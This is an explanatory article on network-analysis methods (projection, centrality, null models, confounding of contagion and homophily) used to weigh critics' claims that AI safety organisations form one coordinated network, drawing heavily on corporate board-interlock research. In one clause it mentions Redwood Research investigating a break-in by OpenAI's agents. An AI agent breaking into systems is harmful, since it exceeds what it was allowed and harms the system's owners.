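# Network analysis of board interlocks, funding ties and co-authorship in AI safety

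## How a network of organisations is mapped and measured

Network analysis is a way of studying people and organisations through the links between them. An analyst records who pays whom, or who sits on whose board, draws these links as lines between points, and measures the resulting network. Critics of AI safety, the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, have used such maps to argue that the field is one interlocking network whose members are in no position to check one another.

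The charge has several versions. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes AI companies, safety organisations, philanthropists and journalism programmes as "a reinforcing system". In a post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) named the cluster "the Anthropic Network", after the AI company, and called for a congressional investigation. People who fear AI make a related complaint. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, directs it at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many early AI safety funders and staff came from that movement.

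A few kinds of organisation recur on the maps. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models. Funders pay for much of the safety work done outside the labs. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety do research, train newcomers or campaign. Evaluators, the best known of which is METR, test the labs' models for dangerous abilities. Policy groups draft proposals, lobby and place staff in government. Some want stricter rules for AI, while others, often funded by the industry, want fewer rules.

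### From records to a map

A network map shows people and organisations as points, called nodes. The lines between them, called ties, are recorded links such as grants or board seats. Researchers must decide which nodes and ties to include, and this decision, called the boundary specification, can change every figure calculated from the map.

Public records rarely show that two nonprofits deal with each other. A foundation's grants list names the foundation and its grantees, and an annual report names a company and its directors. Data of this sort form a two-mode network, in which ties run only between two kinds of node: funder and grantee, or director and board. To get a map of nonprofits alone, the analyst makes a projection, which means dropping the funders and drawing a tie between any two nonprofits that had a funder in common. The board interlock, the oldest object of study in this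 area, comes about in the same way. As *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of the field, explains, two boards interlock if they share a member, and the map of interlocks is a projection of the list of directors. (That is a direct interlock. In an indirect one, directors of two companies meet on the board of a third.)

Breiger (1974), in *The Duality of Persons and Groups*, set out the arithmetic. Let A be a table with a row for each nonprofit and a column for each funder, with a 1 wherever a grant exists and a 0 elsewhere, and let Aᵀ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. Then

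P = A Aᵀ  and  G = Aᵀ A.

Each entry of P counts the funders that two nonprofits share, and each entry of G counts the grantees that two funders share. So one list of grants yields two maps, and neither is more basic than the other. Earlier sociologists had mostly mapped social relations, such as who helps or avoids whom. Breiger distinguished these from common membership, which is what a projection maps. The distinction matters a good deal for maps of AI safety, because an analyst can identify common membership from a list without knowing whether the members have ever spoken.

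Projection loses information. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) gives three different two-mode networks of films and actors that all have the same projection, in which four actors are all tied to one another. In one of the three, each film has only two of the actors, so the six films could be far apart in time and place. Similarly, one funder that supports four nonprofits produces the same projection as six unconnected funders that each support a different pair.

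Projection also fills the map with lines. A funder with k grantees creates k(k − 1)/2 ties among them, so four grantees give 6 ties and a hundred give 4,950. Breiger encountered this problem when he reworked a 1941 study of which of 18 women had attended which of 14 social events. Of the 153 possible ties between the women, 139 (91 percent) were present, too many to distinguish any cliques. Breiger then removed the four events that shared attendees with every other event. The figure fell to 30 percent and two cliques appeared, almost the same ones that earlier researchers had found by laboriously rearranging rows and columns. A few large gatherings had produced most of the ties, and a very large funder has the same effect on a map of grants.

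### Five nonprofits and two funders

A small invented example shows how the main measures work. Funder X supports nonprofits A, B, C and D, and Funder Y supports D and E. Projection links each pair of nonprofits that share a funder, which gives six ties among A, B, C and D and a seventh between D and E.

Density is the share of all possible ties that are present. With n nodes and m ties,

density = m / (n(n − 1)/2).

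Five nonprofits have ten possible ties, and seven of them exist, so the density is 0.7. All five belong to a single component, meaning that a path of ties connects any two of them. In a large network, the biggest component is called the giant component. Claims that "everything is connected" are usually about the giant component, and they are weak because a node needs only one tie to join it. Here, E belongs to the component only because Y gave money to both D and E.

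Centrality measures the position of a single node. The simplest version, degree, counts a node's ties, and dividing by n − 1 turns the count into a share. Betweenness asks how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, gave it the form that analysts still use:

betweenness of k = sum, over all pairs i and j that leave out k, of g(i,j,k) / g(i,j).

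Here g(i,j) is the number of shortest paths between i and j, and g(i,j,k) is the number of those that pass through k. The largest possible value, which only the hub of a star reaches, is (n² − 3n + 2)/2, and dividing by it puts every score between 0 and 1. For five nodes the maximum is 6. D lies on the only shortest path from E to each of A, B and C, so its score is 3/6, or 0.5. Eigenvector centrality, the third common version, makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so ties to well-tied nodes count for more.

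| Nonprofit | Funders | Degree (share of maximum) | Betweenness | Eigenvector (D set to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C (each) | X | 3 (0.75) | 0 | 0.92 |
| D | X and Y | 4 (1.00) | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | Y | 1 (0.25) | 0 | 0.32 |

D has only taken money from two funders, but on a chart it would look like the broker of the field, the node that joins groups with few other ties between them. It is possible that no two of the five have ever met. Freeman counted shortest paths because somebody who sits between two others can hold back or distort what passes between them, and even then called the measure only an index of a "potential for control". This reasoning suits a network of telephone calls or memos, but on a projected map of grants it is quite possible that nothing passes along the lines.

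The figures are also fragile. Suppose a third funder makes two small grants, to A and to E. A and E now have a tie of their own, half of the shortest paths from B and C to E go through A instead of D, and D's betweenness drops from 0.5 to 0.17. Or remove X. Only the tie between D and E is left, and the density falls from 0.7 to 0.1, though the nonprofits may be just as friendly as before. (If the analyst also deletes A, B and C because they no longer have ties, two nodes and one tie remain and the density is 1.)

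### What chance alone would produce

An analyst cannot tell whether a value of 0.7 is high from the number alone. Analysts usually compare it with the value from a null model, a randomised version of the network that keeps some of its features and scrambles the rest. This shows what value to expect from the kept features alone.

For the five nonprofits, the exercise holds fixed the number of grants each funder made and the number of funders each nonprofit has. D has two funders, so it must take money from both X and Y, the only funders. The other four nonprofits have one funder each; X supports three of them and Y supports one. Chance determines only which of the four Y supports, so there are four possible arrangements. All four have a density of 0.7, and D has a betweenness of 0.5 in each. Both numbers follow from the grant counts, so they add no information about how the nonprofits relate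 to one another. Individual ties are no more informative, since A and B share a funder in two of the four arrangements, giving their tie a probability of 0.5 by chance, and D and E share a funder in all four.

Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, studied this kind of test on real data from genomics, international trade and food science. For each pair of nodes, the test calculates the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one under the null model. Well-connected nodes overlap even without any special affinity, so chance can usually explain many of the ties in a projection. But the result depends on which features of the data the null model preserves. Catalano and Mantegna compared four common null models and found that they validated different sets of ties.

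The hypergeometric null model ignores differences in how many ties nodes on the dropped side have, such as the funders in a map of nonprofits. This would be a serious omission in a funding map. If two nonprofits each have one funder out of a possible ten, and every funder is equally likely, the chance that they share one is 10 percent. If one funder makes 91 of every 100 grants and the other nine make one each, the chance is about 83 percent. A field with one dominant donor will have a lot of shared funding even if nobody planned it, and an analyst who tests against the wrong null model will mistake the donor's size for a pattern among the grantees.

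The best-known test of this sort on boards of directors is in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, which used the boards of 914 companies from the 1999 Fortune 1000. The paper measured clustering, the tendency of two people who both sit with a third to sit with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The directors scored 0.588, almost the same as the 0.590 for a random network with the same board sizes and the same number of seats per director. Nearly all the clustering arose because a board of about ten people links all ten to one another. Simulations in *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) suggest the same for some other datasets.

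Still, more boards had very many or very few interlocks than the random network predicted, apparently because people with many seats tend to sit with others who have many seats. The networks of film actors and physicists were also about twice as clustered as their random counterparts. Analysts try to explain such gaps between the real network and the null model.

Homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to have ties with each other, also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Some studies measure it as the share of ties that fall within a category, but that share can be high simply because one category is large. If 90 percent of the people in a network belong to one camp and ties form at random, about 82 percent of the ties will be within a camp. One null model keeps the network as it is and shuffles the labels. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*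 (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, uses 1,000 such shuffles to test whether authors of the same race or gender wrote together more often than random mixing would produce, and reports strong evidence that they did for the largest racial groups. Another null model keeps the labels and rewires the ties without changing how many each author has. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses both null models to study the divide between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics.

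### Four claims that a tie does not settle

Even a tie that passes such a test doesn't show how the two parties are related. Critics of AI safety tend to conflate four claims: that the parties are in contact, that one depends on another, that they share an outlook, and that they coordinate. Bass makes most of these claims in a few lines of his post. He starts from METR's reliance on a foundation that holds Anthropic stock, concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", adds that the people involved are all "the same community", and ends with an "ideological monoculture". But a foundation owning Anthropic stock is a different tie from Anthropic paying METR, and a shared outlook is not a tie.

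Contact is the easiest to establish, but a shared funder is not enough. It takes a record of people meeting or working together, such as a joint paper or a change of job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The move shows that Carlsmith knows people at both organisations. The post also states that Carlsmith speaks for neither, and the move is not by itself evidence that the two act together.

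A nonprofit's dependence on a funder is determined by what share of its income the funder provides, how long its reserves would last, and who else would pay. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding is on hold until AI companies list their shares. A projected map hides this kind of evidence. In the invented example, A and D have almost the same eigenvector score, but if X stops paying, A loses its only funder while D still has Y. To show that the dependence matters, a critic would also need evidence that the grantee softened or dropped a finding, or that a funder withdrew after an unwelcome one.

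Researchers have to measure a shared outlook separately from the ties, using what people write or how they answer surveys. Explaining why people share it is harder. A belief may spread through a tie (contagion), people who already agree may seek each other out (homophily), or both may have looked at the same facts. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues for the third explanation, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is good evidence that this worry can arise without the network, but weaker evidence on whether donors decide which worries get staff and press coverage.

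The safety organisations also disagree on some issues. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement against Anthropic, and its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the lab of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. Such open conflict suggests that the organisations don't all follow a single position, though both sides share the premise that advanced AI is dangerous.

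Coordination means planning together, which can be shown by minutes, messages, an agreed division of work or testimony from participants. For example, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter who said that the three companies were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Finding this out did not require a network map, and such coordination need not be secret or improper. Similar statements in the same week are much weaker evidence, since organisations that follow the same news often react at the same time. Roytburg made this point about the map by researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that Sacks relied on, saying that it contains hundreds of entities with similar language "but not necessarily coordination".

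Sociologists who study companies found a way to infer intention from ties alone. When a director who links two companies dies or retires, the link breaks by accident. If the companies wanted the link as a channel between them, they should replace it. Two studies in the early 1980s found that they seldom did, which suggests that most interlocks were by-products of the search for good directors.

### Elites, boards and the arrival of formal methods

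The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the people at the top of the corporations, the military and the federal executive formed one overlapping group and moved easily between the three. G. William Domhoff took up the idea in *Who Rules America?* (1967) and spent decades documenting it through board seats, social clubs and policy groups.

Formal measurement developed separately. Experiments on small groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1940s linked a central position to perceived leadership and to efficiency in solving problems. Freeman recounts that later experiments often contradicted one another, and that measures of centrality multiplied until it was hard to tell what some of them measured. He tried to clear this up in his paper. By then Breiger had proposed the projection technique to researchers studying director interlocks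 and power structures, and the two lines of work came together.

Domhoff's later *Interlocking Directorates*, on the website Who Rules America, starts from the bank Citigroup, which in 2005 had 13 directors who linked it to 25 other corporations. Only 37 of the 300 possible ties among those 25 corporations existed, a density of 0.12. However, the 25 corporations' 153 directors also sat on the boards of another 214 corporations. Someone could cite the 214 as evidence of a united corporate world, or the low density as evidence against one.

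Domhoff thinks that interlocks very probably did help companies coordinate in the early nineteenth century, based on evidence of ownership as well as board seats. By 1845 a group of 80 men, the "Boston Associates", controlled 31 textile companies that made up a fifth of the national industry. Domhoff is more cautious about recent decades. In his account, directors who meet on boards develop social cohesion and shared perspectives and form the core of a "power elite", but the shape of the network at any moment may mean little. One study of 100 corporations and 109 nonprofits put the food company Sara Lee among the ten most central organisations, though it was only about the hundredth largest company in the country. The explanation was that Sara Lee had recruited several directors whom many other boards also wanted, partly because companies were under pressure to appoint women and people of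 colour. Domhoff noted that the company could become peripheral again once three of them left. Counting board seats cannot show whether such directors change what companies do, so researchers have had to study the companies' conduct.

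## Corporate boards: whether shared directors spread behaviour

In 1996 the sociologist Mark Mizruchi reviewed several decades of research on why companies share directors and what happens when they do. The explanations differed mainly in who gained from the tie. Competitors might share a director to help them collude on prices. A bank might put one of its executives on the board of a company that owed it money, to monitor the loan. A company might invite a banker or an important supplier onto its board in the hope of better treatment, which sociologists call co-optation. Directors also have their own motives, since a second or third seat brings pay, prestige and contacts. Some sociologists also thought that interlocks helped the business elite unite as a class, because the same people kept meeting.

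These explanations imply different things about a tie. It would indicate coordination under collusion, dependence under monitoring or co-optation, and a shared outlook under class cohesion. If a director only wanted another fee, it would indicate little more than contact. A list of directors looks the same in all these cases. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) describes how banks stayed at the centre of the American interlock network for much of the twentieth century, but for changing reasons. Early on, bankers sat on the boards of other companies. By the 1960s, the banks were recruiting well-known chief executives to their own boards. An analyst who looked only at centrality scores could easily have missed the difference.

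Critics responded to much of this work with "so what?". *Networks of corporate power revisited* (Cronin, 2011) describes this response to a 1985 study that mapped interlocks among the 200 largest companies in ten countries, most of them European. The maps had a clear structure, which differed between countries roughly as their capital markets did, but there was little evidence that the structure affected anything. Perhaps boards appointed people they had met while raising money, or drew on a small pool of candidates. Researchers also had little idea how shared directors might influence companies, since hardly anybody knew what passed from one board to another.

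Mizruchi pointed to many studies in which companies with shared directors acted alike. They adopted similar takeover defences, bought other companies at similar rates, paid their chief executives similarly and gave money to similar politicians. Cronin thinks these studies gave a partial answer, but most of the evidence concerned matters that boards decide themselves, and the evidence on company performance was mixed.

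### Pills, parachutes and backdated options

The best-known study on the list is about the poison pill, a takeover defence from the 1980s. A company with a pill gives its shareholders the right to buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires more than a set stake, making the takeover far more expensive. In a study published in 1991, Gerald Davis followed the spread of the pill through the Fortune 500 from 1984 to 1989 and estimated how a company's rate of adoption depended on its interlocks with earlier adopters. According to Chu and Davis's summary, one tie to an earlier adopter raised the rate by about 60 percent and three ties more than doubled it. The rate was highest, at about 2.5 times the baseline, for companies with six ties. No other variable in the study predicted adoption as well.

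Some of this may only reflect being well connected. The coefficients that Chu and Davis reprint include a separate positive effect for interlocks of any kind. By those coefficients, a company with one tie to an adopter was about 40 percent quicker to adopt than a company with one tie to a non-adopter, which is probably the fairer comparison.

Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, studied a costlier decision, the purchase of other companies, using the acquisitions of 327 firms from 1981 to 1990. Managers who sat on other firms' boards tended to imitate the acquisitions they saw there. Haunschild also tested rival explanations and concluded that imitation remained the best one.

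Shared directors did not spread every practice equally. In 1997 Davis and Henrich Greve compared the poison pill with the golden parachute, a large payment promised to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. Companies adopted both in response to the same wave of hostile bids. The pill spread quickly through shared directors, but the parachute spread slowly, mostly among companies in the same metropolitan area. One plausible reason is that directors saw the pill as a defence of the company and were happy to recommend it to their other boards, whereas the parachute looked like a gift to management. The network of interlocks was the same for both practices, so a map of it could not have predicted which one would spread through shared directors.

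In option backdating, a company grants an executive stock options but pretends it did so on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which makes the options more valuable. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby reported in 2009 that companies were more likely to start backdating if they shared a director with a company that already did it. The increase was about a third of the average likelihood in their sample. Poison pills were in the newspapers, so a board could have learned about them without a shared director. Companies had good reason to hide backdating, and it was much harder to learn about from public sources, which makes it more believable that the practice spread through a private channel.

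Companies may also pick up a general habit of copying competitors through their board ties. *Second-Order Imitation*, which used archives and surveys to study large American companies, found that if a company had board ties to firms in other industries that copied their competitors' business strategy, it was more likely to copy its own competitors on strategy, acquisitions and executive pay. Two companies tied in this way could end up with quite different policies, so a study that looked only for matching policies would miss the influence.

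### Why similar conduct does not prove influence

The companies in all of these studies chose their own directors, so the alternatives to contagion are much the same as for shared beliefs. A board that worries about takeovers may recruit directors from other boards that share the worry (selection, a form of homophily). Both companies may also have reacted to a common shock, such as a new law, a fall in share prices or a law firm that sells the same defence to all its clients. Shue (2012), in *Executive Networks and Firm Policies*, gives the example of a wave of mergers among car makers. The chief executives might be copying each other, the car industry might attract people who like building empires, or something might have changed the best size for a car company.

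If one company adopts a practice after another, the later adopter can't have influenced the earlier one, but the order doesn't prove that the earlier one influenced the later. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that the same pattern can arise from any trait that the analyst can't see and that affects both whom people form ties with and what they do later.

In an invented example of this problem, half of all companies are nervous and half are relaxed. Each year, a nervous company without a poison pill has a 40 percent chance of adopting one, and a relaxed company without one has a 10 percent chance. Companies share directors only with others of the same type, and no company influences another. The analyst can see which companies share directors and which have adopted pills, but not which are nervous.

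Now take a company B that did not adopt a pill in the first year, and its interlock partner A. If A did adopt, A is probably nervous, so B probably is too. Given what both did in the first year, the probability that the pair is nervous is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.73,

and B's chance of adopting in the second year works out at 32 percent. If A did not adopt, the probability that the pair is nervous falls to 0.31 and B's chance to 19 percent. So a tie to an earlier adopter raises the rate of adoption by about 65 percent, much like the figure in the real study of poison pills, in a world where nobody copies anybody.

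The analyst in this example has already accounted for B's past conduct. Controlling for size or industry would help only to the extent that these reveal which companies are nervous. Shalizi and Thomas called homophily and contagion "generically confounded" in observational data, meaning that the two can be separated only under special assumptions, such as that the analyst has measured every trait that matters. Davis and Haunschild may still be right, but the same records can arise with or without contagion. Determining whether contagion occurred requires some variation in the ties that the parties did not choose.

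### Classmates, banks and retiring directors

Shue found such variation at Harvard Business School, which has randomly assigned new students to sections since the class of 1949. The school balances the sections on characteristics such as gender and previous industry, which makes an effect slightly harder to find. Students take the whole first-year curriculum with their section, and the sections still matter at reunions decades later. Shue followed the graduates who became top executives at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. She compared executives from the same section with executives from different sections of the same graduating class.

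Pay and acquisition activity varied about 10 percent less among members of the same section than between members of different sections. Under further assumptions about how peers affect one another, a 10 percent rise in the average pay or acquisition activity of an executive's section mates raised the executive's own by at least 1 to 2 percent. There were also significant effects on investment, debt and cash holdings.

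Random assignment deals with selection, but section mates could still have had the same persuasive professor. Shue tested this using class reunions, which take place every five years, so in any given year some classes have just met and others haven't. Executives from the same section were more than twice as similar in pay and acquisitions in the year after a reunion as in other years, and a professor's influence is unlikely to rise and fall on that schedule. Shue also found that when section mates in unrelated industries got raises because their whole industry had done well, an executive's own pay tended to rise too, and by more than when other classmates got such raises. It is hard to see what useful business information the friends could have passed on in these cases. More likely, the executive wanted to keep up, or the friend's raise improved the executive's outside options. Shue does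 not rule out that useful information also spreads between classmates.

The study is about friendship, not shared directors, and most of the companies had no formal link. A map of board interlocks would not show such friendships. Shue opens with eleven friends from the class of 1949, including future heads of Xerox and Johnson & Johnson. Ten of the eleven came from two sections. They helped each other find jobs and took a ski trip together every year for over 25 years.

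The most careful study of shared directors, *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2024), uses an Italian ban on holding posts at two competing banks. Mario Monti's new government introduced the ban in December 2011 as part of an emergency reform package, when Italy was close to default. The people affected had until the end of April 2012 to choose one bank. Barone, Schivardi and Sette argue that the banks could not have foreseen the ban and would have blocked it in normal times. It broke the ties between banks for reasons unrelated to how they priced loans.

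At the end of 2011, 125 of 604 Italian banks shared a director with a competitor. Barone and colleagues counted a bank's loans in a province as affected if the bank and at least one bank connected to it each had at least 1 percent of the local market, and the connected banks together had at least 20 percent. The same bank could therefore have affected loans in one province and unaffected loans in another, which let the researchers compare the rates it charged in each. Because Italian firms tend to borrow from several banks at once, they could also compare the rates that one firm paid to different banks in the same quarter. If the crisis hit a particular firm or bank especially hard, that effect was present on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out.

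After the ban, interest rates on the affected loans fell by 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points) relative to the others, or about 1.5 percent of the average rate. The effect took about a year to become significant and reached 29.2 basis points after three years. Rates also became more varied, as one would expect if the banks had been colluding, since cartel members tend to charge similar prices. The banks did not lend less, and firms that had borrowed heavily from connected banks invested, hired and sold more than other firms.

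Barone and colleagues also explain how a shared director could have kept rates up. Each member of a price agreement has to know whether the others are secretly undercutting it. Outsiders can't easily see what a bank charges on a corporate loan, but a director who sits on both banks' boards can. Their results are probably the best evidence that a board tie can support coordination between rivals, though they come from prices rather than any record of an agreement. The ban seems to have lasted. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reported a study that found no interlocks among the major Italian banking groups at the end of 2019.

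Competitors may not need to share a director for board ties to affect their behaviour. A study of American airlines, cited by Barone and colleagues, found that two competing airlines cut supply and raised prices when their directors met on the board of a third company. Such indirect interlocks might look too remote to matter on a map.

Ties between companies that don't compete seem to work differently. Another team studied how the same Italian decree affected share prices and found that companies that lost their central position in the network had lower returns, so investors apparently valued the connections. Barone and colleagues think that ties across industries carry useful information, whereas ties within an industry reduce competition. However, Barone, Mirenda and Mocetti (2020) studied interlocks and bank lending, and attribute the advantages of a connection mainly to favouritism rather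 than privileged information. This result may be more worrying for anyone interested in dependence, because it implies that a tie can bias a decision-maker without giving them any information.

The newest of these designs uses mandatory retirement ages for directors. In 2023, 69 percent of companies in the S&P 500 had one, usually 70, 72 or 75. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) studies pairs of American companies that shared exactly one director. When that director reaches retirement age, the tie is likely to break, regardless of what the two companies would have preferred. If shared directors spread decisions, the companies should then become less likely to follow each other's example.

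Shi looked at eight corporate actions and found a significant effect for four of them:

| Action by the first company | Increase in the chance that the second follows (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Starts to pay a dividend | 0.27 |
| Raises its dividend by 20 percent or more | 1.01 |
| Sells new shares | 0.64 |
| Splits its shares | 1.07 |

For the other four (ending a dividend, cutting it sharply, buying back shares and merging shares into fewer, larger ones), the estimates were positive but not statistically significant. Shi's estimates are percentage points added to a probability, so they are not directly comparable with the 60 percent figure for poison pills, which is relative to a baseline. Few companies start paying dividends in any given period, so an extra 0.27 percentage points could be a large relative change.

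A director's retirement ends the tie, but it also removes a person who may have been the board's main advocate of dividends. To check for this, Shi ran the same test on periods when the tie had already ended for some other reason, and the retirement age made no difference in those periods. Controlling for shared investors, activist hedge funds and supplier relationships did not weaken the results either.

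Long-serving directors spread behaviour more, and busy ones spread it less. Ties through a company's own top executives had weaker effects than ties through outside directors, and the effects were stronger on boards made up mostly of outsiders. Shi suggests that insiders know their own company well and don't need another company's example, while outsiders rely more on what they have seen elsewhere.

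Shi also mentions that the executive Bill Campbell sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple, and that Apple resumed paying dividends a few quarters after Intuit began paying them. Critics of a network like to tell stories like this, but one alone is nearly worthless as evidence. If the estimate of 0.27 percentage points is right, the great majority of companies in Apple's position would have made the same decision with or without a shared director.

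### The end of the inner circle

Most of the classic studies describe a network that no longer exists. For most of the twentieth century, a few dozen people each sat on five or more major American boards. The sociologist Michael Useem called them the "inner circle". They accounted for much of the network because a director links every pair of boards they sit on, just as a funder links every pair of its grantees. The lawyer Vernon Jordan, who held nine seats for much of the 1980s and 1990s, linked 36 pairs of companies.

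According to Chu and Davis, more than 90 directors sat on five or more major boards in 1974, and at least 75 people still had five seats in 1994. By 2012 only one director sat on five boards in the S&P 500. The rest of the network thinned out accordingly:

| Measure | 2000 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average ties per company, S&P 1500 | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Companies with more than 20 ties, S&P 1500 | 62 | 1 |
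| Average steps between two companies, S&P 500 | 3.21 | 4.23 |
| Directors on six or more boards, S&P 1500 | 17 | 0 |

The number of steps covers only companies in the main component. The food company Sara Lee had the joint-highest number of ties in 2000, with 37. Marathon Oil had the most in 2010, with 21.

The cause seems to have been a change in attitudes to directors with many seats. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was about 2.2 times as likely to get another as a director with one seat. By 2009 such a director was only 0.66 times as likely. The sharpest drop came between 2002 and 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors came to see directors with many seats as too busy to pay attention. An influential adviser to shareholders began to recommend votes against anyone with more than six seats, but fewer than ten people in the country had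 that many, so the rule reflected the change in attitudes more than it caused it.

Chu and Davis's evidence from companies under shareholder pressure suggests that boards' preferences changed, rather than that popular directors started turning down offers. In 1997 a board that faced a shareholder proposal tended to respond by hiring well-connected directors, but by 2009 it tended to avoid them. Chu and Davis then simulated the whole period with and without the observed change in hiring. With the change, the simulated network of 2010 was about as spread out as the real one, while without it the network stayed about as compact as it had been in the 1990s. Changes in how individual boards filled vacancies were enough to break up the American corporate elite, although nobody had set out to do so.

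Other figures seem to show the opposite. Shi reports that the share of directors with more than one seat rose from 10 to 15 percent between 1994 and 2023, in a larger sample of public companies. Both findings can be true, because each director with two seats adds few ties, while the loss of a few dozen people with five or more seats removes many.

Chu and Davis next asked how the thinner network would affect the spread of poison pills. Using the 1991 study's estimates of each tie's influence, they simulated the spread 1,000 times on each of the 1982 and 2010 networks. On average, 62 percent of companies adopted the pill on the old network and 50 percent on the new one. The networks differed more in how many earlier adopters each new adopter was tied to. When adoption was fastest, two thirds of new adopters on the old network had ties to at least three earlier adopters, compared with a quarter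 on the new one.

They ran a similar simulation for political donations. A study of data from 1980 had found that two executives who served on the same board differed by an average of 24 percentage points in the share of their donations that went to Republicans, while executives in general differed by 34. They tuned the simulation to give similar figures on the 1997 board network. When they ran it on the 2010 network, the gap between executives who shared a board widened from 24 points to 30, and moderate donors who gave to both parties nearly disappeared.

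These simulations assume that each tie still has as much influence as it did in the 1980s. They show how much less behaviour could spread through a sparser network, but they can't show whether directors still influence boards. Shi's data, which run to 2023, suggest that directors still have a small influence.

If the old network helped executives defend a common interest, its decline should have weakened them. *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?* (Work in Progress, 2017) reports that well-connected companies could once rely on their networks to fend off activist shareholders, but lost that protection as the network broke up. Activists have since forced out chief executives and won many reforms. But there were other changes in the same years, such as closer public scrutiny of directors after the scandals, so it is hard to say how much of the activists' success is due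 to the network's decline.

### From companies to nonprofits and AI labs

Among AI safety organisations, a shared director is much better evidence of contact than a shared funder because, as Chu and Davis point out, boards meet regularly and face to face. The corporate studies found influence mostly in decisions that boards make themselves, such as takeover defences, dividends and executive pay. By analogy, a shared director might carry a conflict-of-interest policy or a pay scale from one nonprofit to another, but would be less likely to affect the findings of a technical paper that neither board reads before publication.

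Like the Italian banks, rival AI labs compete for the same customers and would like to know each other's plans. If two labs shared a director, the banking study would be more relevant than the studies of dividends. The law also treats shared directors differently when the companies compete.

The statistical methods used to study corporate boards transfer badly to AI safety, mostly because the field has so few organisations. Suppose that 5 percent of unconnected pairs of nonprofits adopt the same policy by chance, and that a shared director raises this to 6 percent, which is about the size of the larger effects that Shi found. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, an analyst would need about 8,000 pairs with a shared director and as many without. Twenty nonprofits make only 190 pairs, and these aren't independent, since each nonprofit appears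 in 19 of them. Detecting an increase from 20 to 40 percent would take only about 80 pairs of each kind, but the better corporate studies give little reason to expect effects of that size.

Outcomes are also harder to measure for nonprofits than for listed companies, which have daily share prices and publish their dividends and acquisitions with exact dates. A nonprofit's most important decisions may be about what to research, whom to criticise and when to stay silent. Some of these, such as a decision not to write a critical report, leave no public record, so an analyst usually can't date them.

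Whether coordination through a shared director is harmful depends on what the organisations are supposed to do. Company directors are supposed to look after their company, and competing banks that coordinate do so at their customers' expense. Two nonprofits with the same mission, which their directors are supposed to advance, might share a director specifically to avoid both spending donors' money on the same project, and most donors would probably approve. Coordination is a problem if one organisation is meant to check the other, as an evaluator is meant to check a lab, or if they present themselves as independent voices after agreeing on what to say. Establishing this requires knowing what each organisation has promised, which the network map doesn't show.

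Natural experiments might still be possible. Term limits, like retirement ages, remove directors on a schedule, and a training programme that randomly assigned participants to groups would resemble the Harvard sections. With so few cases, though, documents are likely to be more useful than regressions. If two nonprofits share a director and one adopts a policy six months after the other, the timing alone fits contagion, selection and a common shock equally well. A draft of the policy with the director's comments in the margin would help more than the timing to distinguish between these explanations.

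## Co-authorship: two maps of who publishes with whom

A joint paper is better evidence of contact than a shared funder. There are also far more authors than AI safety nonprofits, which makes statistical tests more practical. Like a map of board interlocks, a co-authorship map is a projection, and it links two authors if they have written a paper together.

Two co-authorship maps seem to contradict each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published in December 2025, presents AI safety and AI ethics as separate communities linked by only a few people. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post by two social science PhD students at Columbia University, puts over 95 percent of AI safety authors in a single connected component. Both results depend heavily on which papers the analysts included and how they labelled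 them.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Researchers in AI safety mostly study how to control advanced systems, detect deceptive behaviour and prevent catastrophes. Those in AI ethics mostly study bias, privacy and accountability in systems already in use. The two camps have quarrelled for years. Many ethics researchers think the focus on speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers often complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether this disagreement also shows in who works with whom.

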